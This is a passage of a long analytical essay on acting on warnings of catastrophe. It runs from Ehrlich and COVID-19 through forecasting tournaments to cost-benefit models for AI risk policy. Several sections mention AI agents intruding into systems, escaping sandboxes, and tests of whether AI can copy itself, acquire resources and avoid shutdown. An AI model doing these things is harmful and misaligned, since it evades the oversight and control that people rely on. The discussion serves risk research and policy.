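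A successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards, because people act on it and prevent the disaster. This is a weak defence of Ehrlich's famine predictions, because the wheat breeding that did most to refute them began in Mexico in the 1940s, before he made them, and he had written that no crash programme could prevent the famines.

Ehrlich also wanted the United States to stop sending food to countries he considered beyond help. He wrote that the country should have supported a proposal to sterilise all Indian men with three or more children, which he called "coercion in a good cause".

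India's government came close to doing this during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties. Officials withheld wages, housing and ration cards from people who refused to be sterilised, and the police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors sterilised about 8 million people in 1976–77, and an official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths. China carried out more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983, many of them forced.

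Ehrlich did not cause these programmes. India had run a family planning programme since 1952. He was also hardly a lone dissenter, because many governments and foreign donors shared his fear. But the belief that famine was imminent made coercion easier to excuse.

The remedy would have been bad even if the forecast had been right. Preventing births in 1976 could not have fed adults who were going hungry in 1977. Coercion was also not needed to slow population growth. Thailand relied mainly on voluntary contraception, and births per woman fell from about six to about two in roughly 25 years. Indian voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, but most of the people her government had sterilised could never have another child.

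### Airborne COVID-19: a sound warning and a late remedy

Early in the pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) believed that COVID-19 spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and through droplets heavy enough to fall to the ground within a metre or so, so it recommended keeping a short distance from others and washing hands. On 28 March 2020 it told the public flatly that the disease was not airborne. If infected people also breathe out tiny particles that float, someone across a stuffy room can catch the disease, and fresh air and well-fitting masks matter much more.

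There was already evidence that the virus was airborne. On 10 March, 61 people had attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State where one singer had symptoms. Fifty-three of them became ill, counting probable cases, and two died. The WHO's advisers had reasons to doubt airborne spread. A person with measles, which is certainly airborne, typically infects more than ten others when nobody is immune, whereas early COVID-19 patients infected two or three. Researchers had also found the virus's genetic material in air samples, but rarely live virus.

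In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread of Covid-19 and recommend better ventilation, air filters and less crowding. Many of the supporters studied how particles move through air and knew more about this than most specialists in infectious disease. Within days the WHO accepted that airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms could not be ruled out. It did not publish detailed advice on ventilation until March 2021, and it changed its main public explanation of how the virus spreads at the end of April. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist at the time, later said it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

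The WHO had at first advised most healthy people not to wear masks, but it recommended fabric masks in crowded places in June 2020, a month before the appeal, so the appeal does not deserve all the credit for masks. How much masks helped is a separate question from how the virus spread. In a trial covering 600 Bangladeshi villages, promoting surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 11 per cent, a modest effect, though fewer than half of the people in those villages wore masks properly. Opening windows had so few drawbacks that it would have been sensible even if the 239 scientists had had only a moderate chance of being right.

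### The search for a base rate

A government facing a new warning would like to know how often similar warnings turn out to be right. Four famous cases cannot show this, because people remember warnings with dramatic endings.

The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, has many more cases. But most are about harms such as asbestos, where authorities ignored a warning that proved right, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often warnings are right. The agency also acknowledged in the first volume that most of the contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote the chapter on ozone, had helped to discover the ozone hole.

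In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collects 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted. It counts only four as false alarms, which it defines as cases where authorities had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
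|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Authorities never regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting on one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American maize. Only the swine flu case killed people. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and experts who met President Gerald Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare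 nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this.

Hansen and Tickner's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Of the 32 alarms with settled verdicts, 28 were right, or 88 per cent, but they excluded alarms that regulators sensibly ignored. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism after studying 12 children. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. Excluding such a case makes sense when judging regulators, who never restricted the vaccine, but not when judging how often warnings are right. If all 11 alarms that did not lead to regulation were false, the share that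 were right falls to 65 per cent, and if the 32 unsettled ones were false too, it falls to 37 per cent.

The standard for calling a risk real was also looser than for calling it false. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that even non-existent risks could meet the criteria for "real", for example if a disputed statistical association was treated as a proven cause. Monosodium glutamate is listed as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe to eat.

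The selection of cases also limits the inference. Hansen and Tickner took most of their 88 cases from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. The sample therefore over-represents alarms that somebody thought exaggerated, which makes the small number of false ones more impressive. But it leaves out alarms that everyone soon forgot, and most of those were probably wrong. Most of the cases also involve chemicals, food and medicine, where researchers can compare people who were exposed with people who were not.

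The review shows that lists of supposed false alarms need checking, since critics had wrongly included acid rain and passive smoking in theirs. But a government cannot use it to estimate how likely the next warning is to be right. A better study would record warnings when scientists make them and follow every one for several decades.

### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, and R.P. Eddy look for what sound but unheeded warnings have in common. They call the people who give such warnings Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke told Big Think that they judge a case by looking at the person giving the warning, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics.

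Their typical Cassandra is a proven expert who relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Such people are often anxious and sometimes abrasive. Clarke told MIT News that they also invite other experts to prove them wrong. The issue may be hard to take seriously because nothing like it has happened before, which Clarke calls "first occurrence syndrome". Decision-makers may find it too complex or assume it is someone else's job. Critics may have a career or a fortune at stake, or may reject the warning without relevant expertise.

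Rowland fits this description well, and so do many worried AI researchers. In fact the book presents Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning about AI as one of several that might prove right. But Ehrlich fits it too. He was a respected scientist, he used population data, he was deeply worried, and in 1980 he accepted a public bet on whether growing scarcity would raise the prices of five metals. (He lost.)

The main objection to the criteria is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once one knows that it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and told others nothing about the outcome. People who had heard an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who had heard none did. Clarke and Eddy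 knew how their historical cases had ended, so the warnings may look clearer in their book than they did at the time.

Studying only warnings that came true has another drawback. Suppose that one alarm in 20 is sound, and that 80 per cent of the people who raise sound alarms meet the criteria. If 40 per cent of those who raise false ones meet them too, someone who passes has a chance of being right of

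(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 9.5%

The criteria would then double the odds that the alarm is true, but it would still probably be false. Studying vindicated warnings can help to estimate the 80 per cent, but estimating the 40 per cent requires studying people who were wrong. Clarke's claim in *Cultivating Cassandras* that governments are ignoring experts who are "very likely to be right" therefore goes beyond the evidence. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor credits Clarke and Eddy with above-average skill at choosing warnings to investigate, but doubts that they managed to explain how they do it.

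The criteria are more useful for deciding which warnings to investigate, since a one-in-ten chance of disaster is well worth some research. Clarke also suggests having a small group of officials from every cabinet agency look out for such warnings. That would be useful even if most of the warnings they checked came to nothing.

### Where AI differs

In all four cases, people could check the warning against events or experiments while there was still time to respond. Scientists measured the ozone hole over Antarctica, exposed mice to engineered bacteria, counted harvests and traced outbreaks. Nobody could safely run such a test on a superintelligence, and researchers disagree about how far lessons from weaker systems apply to it.

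The ozone layer can recover, though it will take most of a century, whereas humanity could not recover from extinction. That makes waiting for proof more dangerous with AI, though it doesn't make the warning more likely to be true.

Every past prediction of human extinction has either failed or not yet come due, but this would be true however dangerous the world was, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The failure of earlier doomsday predictions is therefore weaker evidence against the AI warning than it seems. Warnings about smaller disasters make a fairer comparison, because people survive to record the ones that were right.

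Governments deciding what to do about AI are closer to the position of American regulators in 1978 than to that of the diplomats who negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The regulators knew of a plausible way that CFCs could destroy ozone, but estimates of the damage were disputed and nobody had yet found the ozone hole. They banned CFCs in most spray cans, which people could easily do without, and still allowed them in refrigerators.

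## Whether evidence and argument change minds

DuPont defended CFCs through more than a decade of argument and stopped only after NASA measured a loss of ozone over the United States. People who disagree about AI have also argued for years, and some of the relevant evidence is now available. Researchers have measured how much argument and evidence each change people's minds.

### The persuasion tournament

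From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI or other threats to humanity. They first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later they saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

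Forecasting contests usually pay people for being right, but that doesn't work for forecasts that can't be checked until 2100. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says the institute instead rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. It also gave prizes for good explanations, which gave people a reason to persuade one another. The table gives the median forecasts.

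| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimates do suggest bias, but the pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence of it,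 because anyone who thought the danger was decades away would forecast the same way.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth of AI experts on this measure, a group of only five people, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another's answers, which may only mean that they knew one another's opinions.

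The experts were also atypical of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which counts AI risk among its main causes, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also blamed the format. They had argued in written comments with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply.

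The two groups agreed much more about what to do next. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the threats, both gave AI the largest share.

### The follow-up

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly studied the case for concern, or that the experts had mostly talked to people who shared their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested these suspicions in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, recruited largely through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. The sceptics read the case for concern and questioned specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise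 that person's view.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left most people alive might not count. Debate explains little of even this small convergence. The sceptics' mean fell while their median rose, so they did not clearly become more worried. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said the reason was the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were paying more attention than these three had expected.

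One of the four explanations the researchers considered for the disagreement was that the two sides did not understand each other. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, so ignorance may explain why some researchers are calm. But the sceptics in the follow-up spent a median of 80 hours on the project, could summarise the opposing arguments well and still rejected them.

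Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

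The effect is so small partly because of how probabilities work. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance that some warning sign will appear. If it appeared, the estimate would rise to 3.37 per cent, and if not it would fall to 0.41:

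0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

Even a sceptic who took this sign seriously, and then saw it, would still be far below the concerned group's 20 per cent.

Differences about the longer term mattered much more. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans cognitively in nearly all economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance. Many of the sceptics therefore thought that AI was dangerous but expected the danger to develop slowly.

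The final explanation was a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in practice. Such starting points are hard to test, and eight weeks of good-natured discussion did not change them.

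Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers can be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. But a group could also keep a mistaken view for a long time if each member waits for the others to change first.

People who are new to the subject change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers from 89 people before and after Nate Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026. Soares co-wrote both the study and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Soares spoke for 13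 minutes and then answered a moderator's objections for about 35, but no opponent made the case against him. A persuasive sceptic might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates, so the result is better evidence that their opinions were loosely held than that Soares is right.

### The reasons researchers give

In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). The usual reason was that it would speed up every other danger and leave society less time to adapt. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

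The figure of 20 out of 25 cannot be generalized to AI researchers as a whole, because Field invited 182 people, finding some by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through acquaintances. The reasons interviewees gave are more useful than the count. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's difficulty in telling a promising idea from a mediocre one.

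Each group had an explanation for the other's opinion. Company researchers said they had watched objections to AI progress fail year after year. Academics pointed out that companies have investors to impress and that AI has a long history of broken promises. One participant said that an academic who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another said that colleagues feared losing funding. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a company that is pursuing it. The groups therefore disagree partly because they have different evidence, since company staff see unreleased models, and partly because they have different incentives. Outside evaluators with access to those models could help show how much each factor matters.

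The dispute seems to be much less about morality than about causes and forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used three language models to split statements about AI risk by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises, then compared about 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. Beliefs about cause and effect made up 29 per cent of the premises but 40 per cent of the basic disagreements, and forecasts 11 per cent of the premises but 26 per cent of the disagreements. Values accounted for only 11 per cent of the disagreements. Facts about the present accounted for 19 per cent of the disagreements, half their share of the premises.

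LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and thinks good AI systems will be able to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks the first serious failure could be the last.

Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and the models had to infer many values that speakers left unstated. But Rosenberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by talking to people directly. That conclusion is somewhat encouraging, because research can test claims about cause and effect but cannot settle what people ought to value. Values probably matter more in arguments about remedies, where people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much freedom or medical progress to give up.

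### Who foresaw the pace of AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table, drawn from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities that participants had given to results AI later achieved. The first three rows are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
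|---|---|---|
| AI's score on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on the MMLU test | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on the QuALITY test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. On climate technology, the experts were too optimistic. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect their own field to advance quickly, which would have made their AI forecasts more accurate.

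Experts have continued to guess too low. In late 2025 the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent almost immediately, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, though a reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

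A group of forecasters who were mostly worried about AI predicted its development in 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed forecasts by 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts were close on four of five tests of AI ability and too low on the fifth, which measured hacking. They expected three leading companies' combined annual revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological and chemical danger from its models to "high", which it did.

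But the worried forecasters expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did. They were thus more accurate about AI than about public opinion. This matters because the danger from AI depends partly on how soon people react to it.

### Why being right about speed is not enough

If only very powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the chance of one is

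P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI)

where the last term is the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists. A good record on test scores helps to establish the first term but says little about the second, which depends on what goals AI acquires, whether people can correct it and how governments respond.

In the follow-up, the two groups disagreed mainly about the second term, the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI. The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90 per cent chance by 2100 and catastrophe 0.12 per cent, which implies a conditional chance of roughly 0.13 per cent (0.12 / 0.90). The concerned group gave 88 per cent and 20 per cent, which implies about 23 per cent. Both results are rough because they divide one median by another. Adopting the concerned group's forecast for the arrival of powerful AI would hardly have changed the sceptics' estimate of the danger.

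The date of AI's arrival matters more. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. A superforecaster who was wrong about the pace of AI therefore has good reason to become several times more worried, but would still be much less worried than the experts.

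Superforecasters have changed their minds about how fast AI will advance. By the spring of 2026, those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to be able to do nearly all non-physical work by 2047, three years earlier than the experts did. Yet 70 per cent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 per cent of the experts. That question was much broader than one about catastrophe, but the answers show that people can accept that AI is advancing quickly and still expect it to turn out well.

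Among the tournament's participants, the institute also found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of any of the long-term risks. So far, neither side can use its forecasting record to show that it is right about the danger.

### What the events of 2026 changed

The sceptics in the follow-up had said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would, and the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July were real demonstrations. But the intrusions matched only part of the crux about METR, because nobody has shown that the agents could avoid being shut down.

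The incidents are therefore compatible with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had concluded five months earlier that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. Sceptics can cite that conclusion as a reason not to hurry, and people who are more worried can reply that it applied only to the models of early 2026.

Each camp has interpreted the attack on Hugging Face to fit what it already believed, as a warning shot, a reason to slow down or a case of bad engineering. All three readings are possible, because an event is strong evidence only if one side thought it much less likely than the other did.

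Facts can even widen a disagreement between people who respond to them correctly. Suppose everyone agrees that an incident of this kind was three times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't. Each person should then triple their odds of catastrophe. Someone who had put the risk at 1 per cent moves to about 3 per cent, and someone who had put it at 25 per cent moves to 50. The gap between them grows from 24 percentage points to about 47.

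METR's estimate in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed had a clearer effect, at least on people who were already worried. Earlier in the year, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). After METR's estimate, he and his colleagues concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). This was a large change to base on one uncertain number, since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Because the estimate concerned the speed of progress, on its own it should change a sceptic's view of the danger much less than it changed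 Kokotajlo's dates.

### What should move each side

Deciding in advance what would change their minds makes it harder for people to explain away new evidence. The observations in the table would be evidence about how dangerous AI is once it becomes powerful, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

| Position | Should become more worried if | Should become less worried if |
|---|---|---|
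| Supporters of a ban | Safety methods that work on one generation of AI fail without warning on the next | The same methods keep working on several much stronger generations, and researchers correctly predict where they will fail |
| Supporters of a case-by-case approach | Evaluators with full access repeatedly miss dangerous behaviour that later comes to light | Evaluators reliably find such behaviour, and companies stop work when they do |
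| Sceptics | Agents escape from well-built sandboxes, or independent testers find an AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | AI becomes much more capable for several years and testers still find no such abilities |

LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face attack is easy to test in this way. If leaky sandboxes were the problem, better sandboxes should stop more capable agents too. Narayanan and Kapoor would need different evidence, because they doubt that anyone can turn scattered incidents into a probability. A regular relationship between the number of small failures and the number of serious ones, like the one astronomers use for asteroid impacts, would partly answer their objection.

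One of Field's interviewees described a drawback of any such test. The more precisely people define a warning sign, the less closely it matches the danger they care about. An AI could copy itself in a laboratory test and be harmless outside the laboratory, or fail the test and be dangerous in some other way. People from both sides should therefore agree beforehand on several observations rather than one.

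They may not have long to do so, because the next large batch of tournament questions won't be resolved until 2030, three years after Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers.

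## How likely a catastrophe must be before acting

Governments may have to act on AI before experts agree on how dangerous it is. Homeowners make the same kind of decision about fire. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $300, so a $100 alarm that halves it saves $150 on average and is worth buying, even though there will almost certainly be no fire.

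### The arithmetic of small chances and large losses

The same reasoning applies to AI, with five quantities:

- p is the probability of a catastrophe if nobody adopts the remedy.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- r is the share of the risk that the remedy removes.
- C is the cost of the remedy, including any benefits of AI that people give up.
- s is the probability of catastrophe that the remedy adds, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer.

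On expected cost alone, a remedy is worth having when

(p × r − s) × L > C

Of the five quantities, only p and L describe how dangerous AI is. The other three, r, s and C, depend on the policy, so people who argue only about the danger leave them out.

Take two invented remedies and a loss of 10,000 units. The cheap remedy costs 1 unit, removes a tenth of the risk and adds none. The costly one costs 50 units and removes half of the risk, but adds 1 percentage point. (If L counted only American lives, at the $10 million each that US regulators typically use, one unit would be about $340 billion, or just over 1 per cent of a year's GDP.)

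| | Cheap remedy | Costly remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, if p = 5% | Falls by 0.5 points | Falls by 1.5 points |
| Net benefit, if p = 5% | 49 units | 100 units |
| Chance of catastrophe, if p = 0.5% | Falls by 0.05 points | Rises by 0.75 points |
| Net benefit, if p = 0.5% | 4 units | −125 units |

The costly remedy is the better choice when p is above about 3.7 per cent. Between 3 and 3.7 per cent, it is still worth having, but the cheap remedy is better. Below 2 per cent, the costly remedy makes a catastrophe more likely.

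Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest probability at which a remedy is worth having:

p = (s + C/L) / r

This threshold is 0.1 per cent for the cheap remedy and 3 per cent for the costly one, so there is no single probability at which governments should start to act. A government considering the cheap remedy needs to know only whether the risk is above 0.1 per cent, not whether it is 2 or 10 per cent. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can supply a reliable p.

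A larger potential loss does not justify a remedy that adds too much risk. If L were ten times larger, the costly remedy's threshold would fall from 3 per cent to 2.1 per cent, but no increase in L could bring it below 2 per cent. Even someone who thinks the future of humanity is infinitely valuable still has to show that a ban or a pause would make humanity safer.

The level of danger can also affect how well a policy works. If AI is dangerous because alignment is very hard, safety research will probably remove less of the danger. A voluntary slowdown, however, may work better when the danger is high. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rival firms and finds that at intermediate levels of risk, they could settle into either racing or slowing down together. At high levels, only slowing down together is stable.

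### Jones's estimate of what to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

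His main example assumes a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending equal to a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He counts only people already alive. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the risk starts at 0.5 per cent, the optimal figure is 8.3 per cent of GDP a year. Giving some weight to future generations raises the figure in the main example to 29.5 per cent.

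Jones then ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk varying between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The largest of these figures fail the inequality's test. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, while lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.6 years of consumption, even at Jones's full value of 180 years of consumption per life. The model seems to count only one year of lower consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. If all ten years are counted, optimal spending in the main example is zero until the risk exceeds about 2.4 per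 cent, and about 8 per cent of GDP a year if the risk is 5 per cent.

A more modest version of Jones's conclusion still holds. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years costs a tenth of a year's GDP. With a 1 per cent risk and the value he places on life, that is worthwhile if it removes about a twelfth of the risk. Nobody has measured whether safety research could reduce the risk that much, though the first few billion dollars would presumably go to the most promising work.

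Jones assumes that AI will be developed anyway and that safety spending adds no danger of its own. His paper therefore supports funding safety work but has little bearing on whether to slow AI down.

### Slowing down when nobody knows what safety research achieves

The value of the time gained by a slowdown depends on what safety researchers do with it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who doesn't know how productive the researchers will be. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling, and that no advance in AI will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

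In the policy he studies most closely, the laboratory spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. It then carries out the development it had planned, a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the remaining seven-eighths also goes to safety.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan's central estimate. At that level it leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have had over five years, including all the value from the first two and a half years. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as estimated, no policy can keep both promises.

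Gan also tests what happens if safety research achieves nothing, and some of the rules then make matters worse.

| Rule, if safety research achieves nothing | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Reserve fixed shares of computing power for safety and customers, which slows development | +5.4 points |
| Allow AI research to use only models from 21 months earlier | +16.8 points |
| Pause for 12 months at the start | −4.7 points |
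| Pause for 12 months, beginning in month 15 | +7.7 points |

In the model, part of the danger grows for as long as a laboratory runs a dangerous system, so slower development means longer exposure. An early pause helps even if it produces no useful research, because AI systems at that stage are still fairly safe and the laboratory later has enough computing power to get through the dangerous stages faster. That result depends on the assumption that a sudden leap is no more dangerous than the same progress made gradually, which many supporters of a slowdown would dispute.

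The 57 and 69 per cent thresholds did not change when Gan replaced the starting figure of 75 per cent with 25, 10 and 5 per cent and tightened the ceiling in proportion. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), he finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent. A sceptic and a worried expert could therefore roughly agree about r while disagreeing completely about p. But both papers assume that the laboratory obeys the rules, and their figures are judgements rather than measurements.

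### The lives lost to delay

A slowdown would delay whatever good AI would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and stop ageing.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if they stayed as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises average life expectancy when

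(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This compares building it now with never building it. When people can wait for safer methods, Bostrom's models usually recommend starting at once if the risk is low, and waiting for up to a few years if it is higher.

His figure for daily deaths amounts to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of these people, a year's delay must lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than are lost by waiting. If p is 5 per cent, the delay must remove 15 per cent of the danger. If p is 0.5 per cent, even removing all of it would not be enough.

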